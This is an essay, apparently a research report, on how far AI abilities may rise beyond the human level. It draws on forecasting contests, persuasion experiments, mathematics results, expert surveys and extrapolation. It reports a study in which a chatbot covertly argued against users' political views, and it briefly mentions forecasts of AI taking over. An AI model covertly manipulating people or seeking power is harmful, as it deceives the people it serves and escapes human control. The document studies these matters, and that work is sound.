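None of these curves marks the human level. People can be tested on predicting the next token, but their scores would be a poor measure of human intelligence because people don't practise the task. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 and found that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By that standard, models passed the human level years before they could do most of what people can.

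Researchers have also not known in advance at what loss a given ability would appear. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Researchers learned that a loss of 0.76 was enough for new mathematics by building a model with that loss and seeing what it could do.

A model that reached the irreducible loss, the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, would be far more capable than the people who wrote the text. For example, a scientist can read a measurement off an instrument, but a model predicting that number has to work out what the experiment would show. The irreducible loss is therefore no reason to expect models to stop at the human level, though it doesn't guarantee that training will take them much further.

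The curves do not flatten near the point where models began to outperform mathematicians. The loss of OpenAI's models was falling faster then than in previous years, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was rising linearly. But the companies were also spending far more on compute each year, and ECI has no human baseline. These results are evidence against a barrier at the human level, but much weaker evidence about how steep the gains are beyond it.

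The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people who used both could see the difference. Another fall of 0.08, from 0.76 to 0.68, would reach the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.3, that step would remove about a sixth of the remaining reducible loss. If it is 0.65, the step would remove almost three quarters, and further pretraining could lower the loss only slightly.

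## How far AI has passed people on real tasks

Training curves don't show where the human level is, so the only way to see how far machines have passed people is to give both the same tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks are like chess, where speed alone lets a program far outperform people. They think that in many other tasks, chance causes an "irreducible error" and people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

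They limit the comparison to trained people, particularly teams, who may use simple automated tools. They also admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasters or limited patience in persuaders. A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, said the evidence would probably falsify both predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI's lead will be small but wrong about the reason. AI and people could perform equally well without either having reached the limit of what is possible.

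### Forecasting

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly tests AI programs, or "bots", against its professional forecasters. In spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus compares the professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score for each season, where zero means that the two teams did equally well.

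| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one side could be several points better. In the individual rankings, the top four forecasters were all professionals, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

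Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was leading on 20 August, with a person second. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, which the news agency AFP described as the first win for an AI. A year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot that Metaculus built from a standard language model had come 37th. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup adds up points over many questions, so it favours entrants that can keep answering them all.

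In a third comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level in July 2026 with superforecasters, the people who do best in forecasting tournaments. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the finding. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but one of its objections is sound. An AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting.

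Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how ForecastBench's entrants did on questions from prediction markets, where they could see the current price. None of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat that price, and 442 did worse. We would expect this if the price were already close to the best possible forecast, but also if most entrants were copying the price and adding small errors of their own.

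How much room is left depends on what a forecaster can find out. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the available information gives an event a probability of *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70 per cent chance it is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22, so perfect judgement would lower the score by 0.01. Suppose that someone who reads more widely discovers that half of these 70 per cent events have a 95 per cent chance and the other half have a 45 per cent chance. That forecaster's expected score falls to about 0.15. In this example, extra information lowers the score about six times as much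 as better judgement does, and it does so by reducing the error that had looked irreducible.

AI can supply extra information. De Neufville thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

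The forecasting half of the prediction has held so far, since AI is not meaningfully ahead of a team of professionals. The reason behind the prediction has much less support, because bots have been level with the professionals for only two seasons, after gaining almost twenty points in a year. Chess programs drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Garry Kasparov in 2003, and within a few years no one could compete with them. Most of the tournament questions are also short-term ones about whether something will happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that we don't yet know whether the same skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

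### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion goes more clearly against the idea that people are already near the limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI (typically for 14 minutes), and then rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved these ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

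| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

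Before coaching, the debaters moved people 3.6 points further than random members of the public did. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, so its lead over them was larger than their lead over the public. But in Go, the machines' lead of two or three stones is much smaller than the gap between professionals and beginners.

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a conversation was than the number of accurate claims.

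At a human pace, the AI argued only about as well as some of the best debaters in the world. Its lead might shrink in a spoken conversation, where a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21. This still doesn't test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They had already objected to a similar experiment with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity of their own accord. A direct test would require persuading people to do something that seriously harmed them, which no ethics board would allow. The experiment does show, however, that people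 are not near the limit of ordinary persuasion by text.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

The effect can be much smaller in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for ordinary purposes. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed it. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

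The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to discuss economic topics. Even after the researchers added features to steer users towards them, four in ten people in the covert group never came across the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, the relevant sentences totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. People whose habits gave the covert chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

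Velez and colleagues did not compare AI with human persuaders, so their experiment doesn't directly support Narayanan and Kapoor. A human canvasser who had to bring up basic income in conversations about holiday plans would presumably struggle too. The experiment shows that a strong ability can have little effect when there are few chances to use it, but not how much stronger the ability could become.

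### Weather and medical diagnosis

Forecasters know much more about the limits of predicting weather than of predicting elections. In weather forecasting, AI competes with simulations based on physics, because people without computers stopped being competitive decades ago. In 2025 Google DeepMind released an experimental model for hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. In DeepMind's tests on past storms, the model's five-day forecasts placed a storm about 140 kilometres closer to its true position than those of the leading European simulation. They were about as accurate as the simulation's three-and-a-half-day forecasts. According to DeepMind, a gain of a day and a half had usually taken more than a decade.

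There is probably not room for many more gains of that size. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues simulated forecasts that started from almost perfect measurements of the atmosphere. Day-to-day weather outside the tropics remained predictable for about two weeks, compared with roughly ten days at present.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged that limit in 2025 using GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model. They adjusted the model's starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed, which kept the forecasts useful for more than 30 days. But they could find those conditions only because they already knew the outcome. When they gave the same conditions to a different AI model, the improvement was far smaller, so part of the adjustment must have been correcting GraphCast's faults. Their result suggests that the two-week limit may be too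 short, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure the atmosphere well enough to forecast beyond it.

In medical diagnosis the gap between AI and individual people is much wider. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested their system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and 21 practising doctors each began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before naming the disease. MAI-DxO was right in about 80 per cent of cases and the doctors in 20 per cent. The doctors had to work without reference books, search engines or colleagues, but even double their score would have been only about half of MAI-DxO's.

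The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, and they cover many specialities. The doctors in the experiment were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to someone else. Much of the AI's lead therefore probably comes from breadth, since no doctor can know every speciality well. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a future system could beat the 2025 one by at most 20 percentage points.

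### Mathematics

AI's most impressive results are in mathematics, where it has solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician working at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge published it in a formal language that computers can check, not as an ordinary paper.

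Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize problems the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. People had solved one of the seven in the 26 years before these results.

Famous successes are a biased sample, because we don't hear about most of the problems that AI failed to solve. The First Proof project avoids this by choosing ten research problems in advance. Mathematicians have already solved each one but not published the answer, so an AI can't have read it. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system in the second round, in June 2026, solved six of the ten.

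First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the next round, in October. Each of five systems got one attempt at every problem, and about 30 referees graded the answers without knowing their source. Every problem had a human proof of at most 12 pages, so these were much smaller tasks than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

People together score ten out of ten on this test by design, because the organisers only accept problems that somebody has solved. Each mathematician had to solve only their own problem, in their own field, with no time limit. Probably few of them could solve six of the ten. The June result therefore puts AI below mathematicians' combined ability on problems of this size, but AI may already have been better than nearly every individual mathematician.

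AI's lead on the Riemann hypothesis may also be smaller than 167 years of failed attempts suggest. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians working without AI announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement that includes the original. If that proof is right, people were about to solve the problem without AI.

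### Why checkable work has gone further

A computer can check a formal proof with almost no risk of error, so it is useful for an AI to try many times. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An AI that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 10,000.

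That is only useful if something can pick out the right answer. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also some wrong ones. For the same AI, the table shows how much we could trust an answer that passed.

| Wrong answers that the checker passes | Passed answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 1 per cent |

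A proof checker belongs in the top row, while a busy expert judging business plans might belong in the bottom row. If so, generating 10,000 plans would mostly produce persuasive bad ones.

Reliable checking also makes very long work possible. If one page in 10,000 contained an undetected mistake, a 250,000-page proof would have about one chance in 70 billion of having no mistakes. With a checker, the AI can find and correct each mistake before going on. The checker's results can also serve as rewards in training, as wins and losses do in games.

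Forecasts can be checked too, but each result carries much less information. If one forecaster correctly says 70 per cent and another says 60, the worse forecaster still has a 30 per cent chance of getting the better Brier score on any single question. It would take about 340 such questions to be reasonably confident which forecaster was better, while a single check is enough to tell whether a proof is correct. An AI learning to forecast therefore gets a far weaker signal from each question, and many of the answers take months to arrive.

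Checking results helps a machine use whatever room for improvement a task has, but it does not create more. Anyone can check a game of noughts and crosses, or check a weather forecast within days, but performance at both has a limit that greater intelligence cannot raise. Mathematics has a great deal of room for improvement, since there is no hardest theorem.

AI may also have more room to surpass people than we can see in work that people have to judge. If an AI gave better advice on economic policy than any economist, economists would still be the ones judging it, and they might prefer the advice they would have given themselves. The lack of visibly superhuman results in such work is therefore only weak evidence that people are close to the limit of how well it can be done. But it isn't evidence that AI has hidden ability either, and AI has had less chance to acquire such ability without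 reliable feedback to train on.

### Speed, breadth and better judgement

Most of these leads come more from how much an AI can do at once than from how well it thinks at each step. The persuasion experiments are the clearest case, because slowing the AI down removed its lead. In forecasting, AI makes up for weaker judgement with more research. The Riemann proof is also far beyond what people could have produced by the same route. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs people have written, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills roughly 15,000 pages.

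Chess provides better evidence of superior judgement. In 2024 DeepMind trained a network that chooses a move from the current position without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. It had learned from billions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching, so training had turned a huge amount of calculation into something like intuition. Training may do the same for other tasks, but most of them have nothing as good as Stockfish to learn from.

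The distinction affects what we can conclude from these results about steepness, though it matters little to someone who just wants an answer. If a system's lead comes from speed or repeated attempts, the lead can grow as hardware gets cheaper even if the system's judgement stays the same, but only on problems where the system has some chance of finding the right idea.

Most of the comparisons also set AI against people working alone, who do worse than groups. In 2019 Michael Barnett and colleagues pooled doctors' independent diagnoses of more than 1,500 cases on an online platform. Individual doctors were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85.6 per cent for groups of nine. These cases were easier than Microsoft's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a panel of specialists would surely have scored well above 20 per cent. The tie at Metaculus is more informative about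 how AI compares with groups, because the bots faced a team of ten professionals.

Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and compare AI with people who are using AI. This comparison is sensible for judging whether people will still have useful work to do, but it is a poor measure of headroom above the human level because a person can always adopt the machine's answer. Even Stockfish is barely superhuman by that standard, since a grandmaster who plays every move it recommends will draw with it.

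## What researchers expect and where they disagree

AI has only recently matched or passed the best people on most real tasks, so nobody can yet measure what happens far above the human level, and beliefs about what happens there depend partly on expert judgement. Thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys, a few writers have argued their positions at length, and even fewer have estimated how much improvement is left.

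### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, 15 per cent of those the team reached. The team asked some of them to assume that unaided machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years and within thirty years of that point. The median of 282 answers was 10 per cent for two years and 60 per cent for thirty.

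This question comes close to asking how far gains extend, but it also covers cost. The full wording in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts a machine as vastly better if it is "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A program no better at law than a good lawyer would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. A respondent could therefore give a high probability while expecting ability to level off near the human level.

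Another 298 respondents estimated the chance that machines would make global technology improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. Their medians were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty, higher than the figures for vastly better machines. That would make sense if large numbers of human-level machines could speed up technology without help from vastly better ones. But different people answered the two questions, so we can't tell whether anyone held both views.

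A third group rated how likely the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was to be broadly correct. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. In the survey's version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers to the same question in a 2016 survey.

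| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 (232 answers) | 2023 (299 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100 per cent | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80 per cent | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60 per cent | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40 per cent | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20 per cent | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was clearly more likely than not to be correct, and nearly half thought it was unlikely to be. Neither side can therefore claim that experts in general support its view.

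The answers also depend on which experts reply. In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of human-level AI. The median answer was 90 per cent among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 50 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers.

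Newer studies have not replaced these figures. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute now questions computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. The panel's best-known result was a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the experts had instead been asked to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario matched events best. Such a share can differ widely from a probability, as someone who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its report.

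Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

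Each camp had an explanation for why the other was wrong. Company researchers said they had watched one supposed obstacle after another disappear, and sceptics replied that the companies need to impress investors. Interviewees also noted that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, agreement inside a company partly reflects whom it hires. The sample is also small, with 25 interviewees out of 182 people invited.

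### Four positions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a great deal of room for improvement above the human level. They think that level is where evolution happened to be when one species began to study minds, so it would be a coincidence if gains shrank at that point. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that an AI strongly superior in only one or two respects might still gain a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

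Smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies also helped the conquistadors, so thinking accounts for only part of their success. The example also shows the effects of a lead, not how hard it is to extend one. The argument from coincidence is stronger. It would be a coincidence for gains to slow near the human level without a specific cause, so anyone who expects them to slow there needs to identify one.

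Robin Hanson objects to drawing a single curve for intelligence because he treats it as a summary of many abilities, each of which improves through its own innovations. Most innovations are small and spread from one firm to another, so he doesn't expect any single system to pull far ahead of the rest of the economy. He does think the whole economy could grow far faster. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that human output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months.

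Language models provide some evidence for each side of that dispute. One general method has produced systems that translate, write software and prove theorems, which fits badly with the view that intelligence is many separate abilities. But rival companies have stayed within months of one another in capability, much as Hanson would expect.

The forum writer DragonGod thinks returns to intelligence fall sharply just past the best human minds, and uses insurance to illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a policy pays out $1 million and each customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. An insurer who is 90 per cent sure that a customer won't claim breaks even. One who is 99 per cent sure makes an expected profit of $90,000. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only $9,000, and 99.99 per cent adds another $900, although each step removes nine tenths of the remaining risk.

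The arithmetic is right, but the example caps the gains, because no insurer can earn more than the premium. In a long chain of dependent steps, the same reductions in error would keep bringing gains. A better forecaster could also insure people whom every rival turns away. DragonGod accepts that prediction is only one part of intelligence and that the question needs much more study. The argument that gains level off near the human level is that evolution should have made us as clever as was worthwhile, but evolution worked under constraints that machines largely escape.

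Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to become far more capable than people but doubts that capability alone will be enough. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he points out that extra pilots don't help an air force with no spare planes. Intelligence is limited in a similar way, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, some data doesn't exist yet, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. Amodei still guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

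Amodei's tenfold speed-up would be enormous by historical standards, though far smaller than the factor of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares give for speed of thought. The two figures are compatible because Amodei's covers the whole process of producing medical advances, not just the thinking. He also expects very capable systems to find ways around some of the obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments, so the speed-up could eventually exceed tenfold.

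### Estimates of the distance to the limit

Most people who believe in a distant limit don't say how distant it is. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave an estimate in their 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated that once AI can do all the work of AI research, AI software could still become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limit. The best possible software would therefore need between a millionth and a ten-quadrillionth of the computing power to do the same job.

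If software efficiency tripled every year, roughly the recent pace, gaining 6 orders of magnitude would take 13 years and gaining 16 would take 34. Davidson and Houlden thought automated research would probably go faster, though not without limit. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten.

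How much ability gains in efficiency would add depends on how ability is measured. A tenfold gain in efficiency has about the same effect as ten times the compute. Under the corrected scaling law for language models, six such gains would leave 9 per cent of the loss above the floor and sixteen would leave 0.15 per cent, so the last ten would lower the loss only slightly. In Hex, on a board large enough that perfect play was still far off, each of the sixteen gains would add about 500 Elo points.

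The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, also assumes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that progress eventually levels off at "the limits of intelligence". The group defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the best researcher's judgement about experiments is roughly four times as productive as the median researcher's. If such advantages multiply, a machine whose lead over the best researcher was twice as large as that researcher's lead over the median would be 16 times as productive as the best researcher. That would transform a laboratory, but it falls far short of the end of Davidson and Houlden's range.

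The best-known forecasts of November 2026 are about dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

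These forecasts differ by more than a decade, but they are about when AI will reach the top of the human range. Someone could accept Erdil's dates and still believe that 16 orders of magnitude lie beyond that range, or accept the earlier dates and expect progress to stall soon after AI reaches it.

### What divides them

Researchers disagree partly about whether the human level is special. DragonGod thinks returns collapse at roughly that level. Chollet thinks people are already close to the best possible learner, and Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are close to the limit on some important tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares see nothing special about the human level, and Hanson's and Amodei's positions don't depend on whether it is special. Results from games and engineering favour Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, since machines have passed the human or animal level in many areas without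 any sign of a barrier.

People who agree about that can still disagree about what AI research needs. Compute was the most common constraint in Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, coming up in 11, while data came up in five. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with only half as much of each input. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they were right, a million automated researchers sharing the same computers would help less than you might expect from their number. But a surprisingly large number of people answered 0 or 100 per cent, so some may have misunderstood the question.

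In the AI Futures Project's model, once AI writes all the code, a company still has limited computing power for experiments, so further gains depend on choosing better experiments, a skill researchers call taste. Progress accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, it peters out until more computing power is available. Fifteen of Field's interviewees similarly distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and most expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

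The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that compute for experiments probably also explains some of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but companies also use a lot of compute for experiments. If that compute drove much of the acceleration, AI labour contributed less to it, and the feedback loop is weaker than it looks.

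Tadepalli's other objection matters more for what happens above the human level. Forecasters often treat the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that outperforms experts at nearly everything as one more stage of AI research. People who expect slower progress tend to disagree, because they think the step requires data from outside AI research, which machines may have to collect slowly. METR measured progress in automating AI research, so its findings aren't evidence for or against a ceiling further on.

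Slow experiments and missing data, two of the obstacles in Amodei's essay, can slow the growth of an AI's abilities as well as delay its useful results. An AI has to learn medicine or economic policy from evidence about the outside world. If that evidence arrives slowly, the AI's ability in those fields will grow slowly too, however good it becomes at designing its successors.

### Forecasts that moved in 2026

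The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts, so we can see how they change. The table draws on its 2025 model, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the two later updates. Among the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo usually expects the fastest progress.

| When | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The model's date for fully automated coding moves from 2027–28 to 2032 |
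| First quarter of 2026 | Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier, and the forecasters become somewhat more confident |
| November 2026 | Every forecaster expects AI to surpass the best AI researchers in 2027; Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this before 2029 |

The group has revised its forecasts in both directions, which suggests that it isn't just defending its original scenario. But the December revision came more from rebuilding the model than from new evidence. In August, Kokotajlo felt more confident because three methods had given almost the same date. Three months later, METR's report implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the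 mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

The agreement in August was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. The November revisions have a similar weakness, because if several people revise their forecasts after reading one report on one company, we should count that mostly as one piece of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects several revisions from the weeks after METR's report. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

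One problem with surveys is that the forecasts depend on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues gave people a probability and asked for a date, the forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years. When they gave people a date and asked for a probability, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 34 years out. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116.

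Mathematics is one of the few areas where forecasts can already be tested. In 2023, respondents put even odds on AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years, and AI did so in three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts still disagreed widely in 2025. A quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at around 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter put it at around 30 per cent or lower. The second group was much too pessimistic about mathematics, although one early success doesn't refute a forecast that allowed for a wide range of dates.

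People who extrapolated from hardware have predicted dates better than one might expect. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010, then revised the date to 2040. Three forecasts are little evidence, though, and people are more likely to remember the good ones.

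Expert judgement therefore deserves some weight on how soon AI will reach the human level, mostly as a reason to take a wide range of dates seriously. Even the 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) agreed that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. Expert judgement deserves less weight on what happens far above the human level, because nobody has a record of successful predictions about it. In 2023, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years earlier than they had expected in 2022. But their median estimate of the chance that vastly better machines would follow within two years was 10 per cent in 2016, and it was the same in 2022 and 2023. They had seen plenty of new evidence about how quickly AI was approaching the human level, but almost none about how far it could go beyond it.

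## How far the curve can be extrapolated

The main alternative to expert judgement is extrapolation, which extends measured curves beyond the range of the data. It has worked fairly well for many technologies over a decade or two. But the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, and it can be just as hard to tell whether an S-curve will level off at a low or a high ceiling.

### How a ceiling stays hidden

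Suppose that two abilities both start at 0.1 on some scale and follow S-curves with the same early growth rate. One has a ceiling of 10 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. If *L* is the ceiling and *G* is how many times the ability would have multiplied with no ceiling, the level it has reached is:

level = *L* / (1 + (*L*/0.1 − 1)/*G*)

| Growth if there were no ceiling | Level with a ceiling of 10 | Level with a ceiling of 1,000 |
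|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10-fold | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 100-fold | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 9.1 | 91 |
| 10,000-fold | 9.9 | 500 |

In the second row, one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other, but the levels differ by only about 8 per cent, which is too little to detect when the measurement error is 10 per cent. Even someone who knew the growth rate exactly couldn't tell the curves apart until the lower one had passed about a fifth of its ceiling. Forecasters have to estimate the growth rate from the same data, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart.

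Growth past one possible ceiling doesn't show where a higher one is. After 1,000-fold growth, the second ability is at 91, while an ability with no ceiling would be at 100. An observer could rule out a ceiling of 10, but could not tell a ceiling of 1,000 from no ceiling.

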